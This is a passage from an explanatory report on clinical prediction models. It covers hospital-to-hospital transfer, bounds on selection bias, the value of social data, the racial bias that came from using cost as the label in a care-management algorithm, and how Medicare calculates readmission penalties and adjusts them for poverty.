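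The researchers trained on five large databases and tested on a sixth, and kept three unusual databases only for testing, including one from a Chinese children's hospital. In a decision-tree version that predicted creatinine a day ahead, the penalty reduced the squared error by about 1% in four databases and 3% in the children's hospital. In several databases, a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many of them to achieve the same gain.

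However, these gains depend on choosing γ well, and a hospital can't know the right value without local data. The usual approach is to leave out each training database in turn and see which γ works best. This typically gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual databases. Differences in error between databases were also much larger than any reduction from the penalty.

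It is also uncertain whether the penalty works by removing confounding. The penalty still helped when Londschien and colleagues replaced the database labels with diagnosis codes, which violate the theory's assumptions because staff assign them after the stay. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. But in the linear version, the best γ fell about tenfold whenever they made an ordinary penalty on model complexity ten times as strong, so part of the benefit may come from simplifying the model.

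A stable model is also not necessarily causal. For the invented Hospitals A and B, a model with an extremely large γ would predict the right number of deaths in both, but only by giving patients with high creatinine a 35% risk and all others a negative risk.

Recent evidence therefore supports a small and uneven advantage over ordinary training. Using local data can help more. For the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients performed as well as the imported one. The researchers recommend using an imported model unchanged if there are very few local patients, adjusting it if there are more, and training a new one instead once there are enough.

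### Estimating the harm from selection before a model moves

Outcome data are often unavailable for the population in which a model will be used. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) calculates how large a model's average error could be in that population, given only partial information about who ends up in the training data.

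In an invented example of the calculation, a hospital's model predicts that everyone will survive, so its error rate is the death rate. Low income and disability each affect how likely a person is to enter the hospital's data. The developer knows how income is distributed in the target population but not how many people at each income level have a disability.

| | Low income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
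| Share of the hospital's patients | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the target population | 40% | 60% |
| Death rate without a disability | 10% | 5% |
| Death rate with a disability | 20% | 10% |

In the hospital, 10% of each income group has a disability, so the two groups' death rates are 11% and 5.5%, and the model's error rate is 6.6%. Reweighting the patients to match the target population's incomes raises the error rate to 7.7%. The bound assumes the worst case for disability, which gives 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10%, or 14%. If 30% of each income group in the target population has a disability, the true error rate is 9.1%. Reweighting by income alone therefore underestimates the error rate, while the bound holds but is well above the true rate.

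In general, the bound is the average of w × φ × loss over the hospital's patients, where loss is the penalty for each prediction. The weight w is the patient's income group's share of the target population divided by its share of the hospital's patients. The factor φ is how often the patient's combination of features and outcome occurs in the subgroup where it is most common, divided by how often it occurs in the whole income group. For a low-income patient who died, w is 40/20 and φ is 20/11.

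The calculation assumes that, among people alike in every cause of selection, those in the hospital's data have the same features and outcomes as those outside it. It also assumes that every kind of person in the target population appears in the data, and that no loss is negative. The developer needs individual-level data from the target population on at least one cause of selection, and averages and variances for the other recorded variables that might affect selection. An algorithm uses these to identify which of those variables do affect it.

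The bound requires the hospital to have recorded every cause of selection, although the target data can be incomplete. If people who arrive late are overrepresented and the hospital didn't record the delay, the bound can be too low. It can also fail if hospitals treat similar patients differently, because being in the hospital's data then changes the outcome.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 people in All of Us, a large US health research programme. They simulated a biased hospital dataset by selecting people according to characteristics such as income, insurance, education, housing and self-reported health, then checked the method's upper bound on error against the full group. In one set of tests, people with insurance and stable housing were more likely to be selected. Across 30 prediction tasks with a more complex selection rule, the bound was at least as high as the true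 error, within a small tolerance, in 97% of cases. The best alternative achieved this in 82%.

That comparison favours the bound because the alternatives estimate the error rather than set an upper limit on it, and an unbiased estimate should be too low about half the time. The study measured error by log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most. On average, the alternatives were too low by only 0.01, while the bound was too high by 0.06. The researchers also chose tasks in which selection had raised the log loss by at least 0.03, so the tests do not show how often the bound would cast doubt on a model that transfers well.

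They also treated MIMIC-IV as the biased dataset and All of Us as the target. The bound was close to the true loss of performance for predictions of high blood pressure and diabetes. It also indicated some loss for predictions of death in hospital, but All of Us lacked the data to check this. Two verified tasks are too few to establish that the bound is reliable. A high bound is a good reason to collect local data before using a model, but a low one is reassuring only if the developer has identified and recorded the main causes of selection.

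### Whether social data improve predictions

Yang and colleagues linked MIMIC-IV to county-level data and tested whether adding information about social circumstances improves predictions. For 42,665 ICU patients who had stayed in hospital at least three days, they predicted death in hospital, death within a year and readmission within 30 days, with and without the county data.

The AUC did not improve for any of these outcomes. For readmission, a model using demographics, comorbidities, laboratory results and severity scores had an AUC of 0.67 with or without the county data. The county data alone gave 0.57. The researchers repeated the readmission test on patients from more than 35 hospitals in All of Us, where living conditions varied more, and again found no change.

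Adding county data sometimes improved calibration. In models that also used doctors' notes, it reduced the average calibration error for death in hospital from 0.11 to 0.03, and the false alarm rate from 9% to 4%. For readmission, the calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.35 and the false alarm rate from 35% to 27%. But in both cases the models detected fewer of the patients who had the outcome. Lowering every patient's predicted risk would produce the same pattern, even if the models were no better at identifying who is at risk. Only about 6% of these patients were readmitted, so a calibration error of 0.35 means the predictions were still far too high, and rescaling them would have reduced the error much more than adding county data did.

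Yang and colleagues conclude that social data can help specific groups, such as older or Black patients with diabetes. Their results for five groups include 405 comparisons of calibration, false alarms and detection. Adding county data significantly improved performance in 19 comparisons and significantly worsened it in 14. At the 5% threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences, so these results only weakly support their conclusion.

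Other studies of neighborhood data mostly agree. Schuler, O'Súilleabháin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Models*, found that neighborhood data did not improve predictions of mortality or use of care among 2,951,588 insured adults. In the Chicago diabetes study, neighborhood deprivation was not significantly associated with diabetes after adjustment, perhaps because almost all the patients lived in deprived areas. *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk*, however, reports that social data substantially improved accuracy. Yang and colleagues note that studies with data on individuals generally find a benefit. The negative results may therefore have more to do with the limits of neighborhood averages than with poverty being unimportant.

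Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*, included insurance type in a model of 422,622 admissions. It belonged to a block of 93 features that also covered age, race, marital status, length of stay, and where patients were admitted from and discharged to. This block accounted for almost half of the model's total reduction in training error. Scrambling the block in the test data reduced the AUC by 0.112, from 0.740 to about 0.63, but retraining the model without the block reduced it by only 0.037. Diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results compensated for the other two-thirds of the loss, which is further evidence that other columns can substitute for deleted ones.

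The study does not isolate the contribution of insurance or report calibration. The AUC was 0.75 for both Medicaid patients and the "Other" group, and 0.71 for Medicare patients. The lower Medicare figure probably reflects age, since the AUC fell steadily from 0.79 in patients under 40 to 0.67 in those 85 and over. Najafi and colleagues warn that error rates at a single threshold differ between groups but give no figures.

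Such differences in error rates could be large even if a model predicted every patient's risk correctly. Their readmission rates were 25.8% for Medicaid patients and 18.1% for the "Other" group. Suppose these groups contain only patients with a true risk of 10% or 40%, and the model flags everyone at 40% for extra help. Among patients who would not have been readmitted, it would flag 43% of those with Medicaid and 20% of the others. Among those who would have been readmitted, it would miss 18% of those with Medicaid and 40% of the others.

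Yang and colleagues found higher false alarm rates for patients from counties with low incomes, little education or heavy use of public transport. They suspect bias, but higher true risk in those counties could produce the same result. The label is another possible cause, because MIMIC-IV records returns to only one hospital. A flagged patient without a car who goes to a nearer hospital, or stays at home despite needing care, counts as a false alarm.

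### Whether risk models should include social variables

The best argument for including social variables is that a model without them can underestimate disadvantaged patients' risk and so deny them help. *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays* mentions that the American Heart Association has added a neighborhood deprivation index to PREVENT, its cardiovascular risk calculator. Doctors use such calculators to decide who should get preventive treatment. If two people have the same blood pressure and cholesterol but one lives in a poorer area, the index can lead doctors to treat that person earlier. Whether deprivation causes the extra risk doesn't matter for this purpose, as long as the risk is real and the treatment works equally well for both people.

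The argument reverses when a high predicted risk leads to less care. If a hospital short of ICU beds gave priority to patients with the best chance of survival, counting poverty would lower poor patients' priority, partly because similar patients had received worse care in the past. The best argument for omitting social variables is that patients should not lose treatment because of their insurer or address. A related worry arises over whether to adjust hospital penalties for poverty. Omitting social variables also reduces accuracy only slightly if the only social data available are neighborhood averages. But the predictions would still reflect social influences, and any underestimate of poor patients' risk would remain.

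A compromise is to leave social variables out of the model and use them only to audit it. Developers can then find groups whose risk the model gets wrong, but a patient's insurer does not directly affect the score. Yang and colleagues add that hospitals can use such audits to find practical remedies. A hospital that finds a high error rate among people without cars might offer transport to appointments, but it would not see the need for this if it compared patients only by race.

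But audits can miss problems. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a clean result can mean there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. They tested an audit procedure on artificial data with known disparities. Its check for the source of a disparity was correct in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it identified none of 48 cases and gave no warning. Correcting a disparity can also reintroduce the social variable, as with separate X-ray thresholds for each insurance group. In the artificial data, separate thresholds for each group reduced differences in error rates in all 48 runs.

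The choice should therefore depend on what the score is for. Including social variables is reasonable when a higher score brings extra help and tests show that they improve calibration for the people concerned. Omitting them is safer when a higher score could keep a patient from getting treatment. An audit is worthwhile in both cases, but it requires hospitals to collect social data even if the model doesn't use them. Collecting these data is difficult even in research. Yang and colleagues report that fewer than 15% of All of Us participants had completed its survey on social circumstances.

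## Systems in use that rank patients or penalize hospitals

Auditors usually compare a model's predictions with its label, so they can miss a fault in the label itself. In 2019 researchers described such a fault in a commercial score that US health systems were using to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted what a patient's care would cost, but health systems treated it as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

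### A cost score used to find the sickest patients

Care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use scores to decide whom to offer them to. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites an industry estimate that such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial tool closely, but these researchers had one tool's inputs, predictions and label, as well as the patients' later health records.

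The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All of them had insurance, mostly commercial. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the current year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs, procedures and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

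At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. These measurements matter because the illness count relies on diagnosis codes, which depend partly on access to care. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the count would understate the gap.

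Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap was, but it is not an estimate of what a corrected score would achieve, because the simulation never brought in sicker White patients from below the threshold and it used patients' actual illnesses, which a score would have to predict.

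### Why accurate cost predictions hid the gap

The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059, respectively. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients.

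The diagram for this problem has two arrows ending at the label:

illness → cost ← access to care

Suppose a year's care costs $2,000 per chronic illness for patients who can easily see a doctor and $1,500 for those who can't. A patient with three illnesses and good access costs $6,000, and so does a patient with four illnesses and poor access. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score, even though the second patient has more illnesses, and testing it on held-back patients would find no errors.

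A cruder model that used only the number of illnesses would rank the sicker patient higher. However, it would overestimate costs for patients with poor access to care, which would appear as an error in an audit of cost calibration. Correcting that error would move the sicker patient back down the ranking.

Access to care is a hidden confounder here because it affects both past claims and future costs. This score still forecast costs correctly where hospitals used it, unlike the creatinine model from Hospital A, which gave wrong forecasts when it moved to Hospital B. The fault in this score was using cost as the label for need.

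Insurance alone doesn't ensure equal access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty reduces spending on insured patients through lack of transport, inflexible jobs and child care needs. Discrimination and mistrust could also reduce it. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. In their own data, Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This is consistent with delayed care, though the researchers did not measure how much each cause contributed.

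Developers had reasons to choose cost as the label. Insurers record it for every patient, the programmes aim partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce spending overall. Even if saving money were the only goal, it might be better to predict the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, which the programme could help patients avoid.

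### Changing the label

To test this, the researchers trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
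| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. None of the three labels measures the programme's treatment effect, which is how much a patient would benefit from it. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, which is plausible, but the study did not test this assumption.

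Doctors' judgment did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. With about 1,300 enrolments, chance could explain that difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training method but changed the label to an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

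Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health, which the test measured. The result is still useful because it shows that developers could remove most of the measured gap without collecting new kinds of data. But the diagnoses behind the new label also depend on access to care, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may still look healthy.

Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come on bias since the study in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) argues that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect inequity, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. Runquist wants hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors, and offers a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses.

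For a score like this one, the vendor could most usefully disclose the label, meaning what the model was trained to predict. A hospital could then compare the scores with other measures, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood pressure and laboratory results.

### How Medicare calculates readmission penalties

Medicare's regulators also use a convenient label, treating readmissions as a sign of poor hospital care although patients' circumstances affect them too. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says on its *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* page that the programme began cutting payments to hospitals with excess readmissions in October 2012. The programme counts unplanned returns within 30 days after heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease, bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacements. The cut can be up to 3% and applies to a hospital's base payments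 for all traditional Medicare stays, not only those for these six conditions and procedures.

Rau (2020) explains that the programme's designers wanted to offset the financial reward hospitals get from readmissions, since Medicare pays them for both stays. Michael Millenson, a health quality consultant whom Rau interviewed, considers the penalties imperfect but useful.

For each condition, the programme calculates

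excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions / expected readmissions

The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) describes the calculation. A statistical model first estimates each patient's chance of readmission if an average hospital had treated them, and the sum of these chances is the expected number of readmissions. The model then repeats the calculation with an estimate of the hospital's own performance to get the predicted number. This "predicted" number is an adjusted version of the readmissions that happened, not a forecast. For hospitals with few patients, such models pull the estimate towards the average, so a few unlucky cases do not produce an extreme ratio.

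A new measure for sepsis uses the same method and adjusts for age, comorbidities, signs of frailty and the severity of the infection. It does not adjust for complications that arise during the first stay, so harm caused by the hospital does not raise its patients' estimated risk. But the programme's risk models do not account for patients' socioeconomic position, as McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues explain in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method* (2019).

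Leaving poverty out of a prediction model makes some forecasts wrong. When hospitals are judged by the ratio of predicted to expected readmissions, the omission also attributes the effects of poverty to the hospital. Undiagnosed illness could likewise make a hospital look worse, because patients appear healthier than they are, which lowers the expected number of readmissions.

### Penalties at hospitals with many poor patients

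Until 2018, the programme penalized a hospital if its ratio for any condition was above 1. Hospitals with many low-income patients were penalized more often than others, and in 2016 Congress ordered a change. Since October 2018, the start of fiscal year 2019, Medicare has sorted hospitals into five groups by the share of their Medicare stays in which the patient also had full Medicaid benefits. It compares each hospital's ratio with the median of its group.

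McCarthy and colleagues applied both rules to the same readmission data from 3,173 hospitals, so the differences between the first two rows of this table come from the rules alone. Their analysis covered four of the six conditions and left out the two surgical ones. The last two rows show the actual payment cuts in consecutive years.

| | Fifth of hospitals with the most patients on both programmes | Other hospitals |
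|---|---|---|
| Penalized under the old rule | 91.6% | 75.9% |
| Penalized under the new rule | 77.6% | 74.4% |
| Median payment cut in 2018 (old rule) | 0.46% | 0.32% |
| Median payment cut in 2019 (new rule) | 0.28% | 0.35% |

The new rule nearly closed the gap in who pays penalties. That was almost inevitable because the rule compares each hospital with the median of its own group, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the new penalties measure care more accurately. The slight rise in penalties at other hospitals was also to be expected, because the law requires total payments to stay the same as under the old rule.

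The design also explains why most hospitals pay a penalty. For each condition, about half the hospitals in a group are above the median, and a hospital is penalized if it is above the median for even one condition. If results for four conditions were unrelated, 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, of hospitals would pay. The real share is lower partly because hospitals that do well on one condition often do well on others, and partly because the programme ignores conditions for which a hospital has fewer than 25 eligible patients.

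Under the new rule, 217 hospitals no longer faced a penalty and 89 others became liable for one. Those that no longer faced a penalty were mostly small, with a median of 65 beds, compared with 176 at hospitals penalized under both rules.

### Whether penalties should allow for poverty

McCarthy and colleagues argue that poor patients often have more severe disease, less support and worse living conditions, none of which a hospital controls. Penalties can take money from the hospitals whose patients need the most help, and may discourage hospitals from treating poor patients. But hospitals with many poor patients may also give worse care, and adjusting for poverty could then excuse that care and remove a reason to improve it.

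Both concerns can be right. In an invented example, 24% of poor patients and 19% of other patients return within 30 days at hospitals with average care. A fifth of patients nationally are poor, so a risk model without data on poverty predicts that 20% of every hospital's patients will return. At both Hospital C and Hospital D, 60% of patients are poor. Hospital C gives average care, while worse care at Hospital D adds two percentage points to every patient's risk.

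| | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions among poor patients | 24% | 26% |
| Readmissions among other patients | 19% | 21% |
| Overall readmission rate | 22% | 24% |
| Ratio to the expected 20% | 1.10 | 1.20 |

The old rule would penalize both hospitals, although Hospital C did nothing wrong. Under the new rule, the penalties depend on the other hospitals in their peer group. If most resemble C, the median is 1.10 and only D is penalized, which is fair. If most resemble D, the median is 1.20 and neither is penalized, despite D's worse care. The overall rates cannot distinguish these situations, because poverty and worse care raise them in the same way.

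Comparing patients within each hospital would help. The gap between poor patients and others is five percentage points at both C and D, so it cannot come from the difference in care between the two hospitals. A risk model that estimated the effect of poverty from these within-hospital gaps would predict that 22% of patients return at each hospital, giving a ratio of 1.00 for C and about 1.09 for D.

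This method would still excuse a hospital that treated its poor patients worse than its other patients. It also requires a measure of poverty for each patient. Medicare has records of which patients are on Medicaid, but Medicaid enrollment is an imperfect proxy for poverty.

The current groups are cruder because they use only a hospital's overall share of patients with Medicaid. In McCarthy and colleagues' data, the boundary of the top group was 30.98%, so hospitals with shares of 30.9% and 31.1% faced different standards despite having almost the same mix of patients. An advantage of the groups is that they change only the payment and not the risk model, so a high readmission rate at a hospital with many poor patients still appears in the published figures.

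*Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* offers some evidence on how hospitals responded before the rule changed. It compared readmission rates in 2009–10 with those in 2014–16. Rates for heart attacks and heart failure changed about as much at safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, as at other hospitals. For pneumonia, rates fell by 0.23 percentage points more at safety-net hospitals.

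Safety-net hospitals therefore kept pace with other hospitals even though the old penalties made no allowance for poverty, which weakens the argument that those penalties prevented them from improving. But both kinds of hospital faced penalties, so the comparison cannot show that the penalties caused the improvement. It also does not explain why safety-net hospitals had more readmissions to begin with.

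### The rules in 2026

Medicare still compares hospitals within groups that have similar shares of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid, and average penalties are still similar across the groups. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026* that the average payment cut for fiscal year 2026 was 0.33% at hospitals with the highest share of these patients and 0.35% at those with the lowest. About 22% of hospitals had no penalty.

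For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, HFMA estimates that 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals (83%) will pay penalties, which will total 0.48% of the penalized hospitals' payments. Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the measures now include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, and cover two years instead of three (RISE, *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals*). The size of a penalty still depends only on payments from traditional Medicare (BDO, *5 Key Updates in the Medicare FY26 IPPS and LTCH PPS*).

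CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) announced that sepsis will count towards penalties from fiscal year 2030, after two years of confidential reports to hospitals. HFMA reports an estimate that the change will save Medicare about $170 million more through penalties.

Medicare has dropped other policies related to poverty. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that the agency removed a "Health Equity Adjustment" from a separate programme that pays hospitals for performance. BDO reports that it also stopped measuring whether hospitals screen patients for social needs. Hospitals can still ask about housing or transport, but they have less reason to, and the answers could help separate the effects of poverty from those of poor care.

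Maryland runs its own readmission programme, in which the state's hospital regulator, the Health Services Cost Review Commission (HSCRC), pays hospitals for narrowing a disparity gap in readmissions. The reward starts at 0.25% of inpatient revenue for a hospital on course to halve its gap over eight years, and reaches 0.50% for one on course to reduce it by three-quarters.

A hospital cannot earn this reward just by doing no worse than its peers. But a gap can also narrow because better-off patients start returning more often, so the regulator needs to follow the rates for both groups. Maryland also plans to monitor emergency department visits after discharge and observation stays, which don't count as readmissions.
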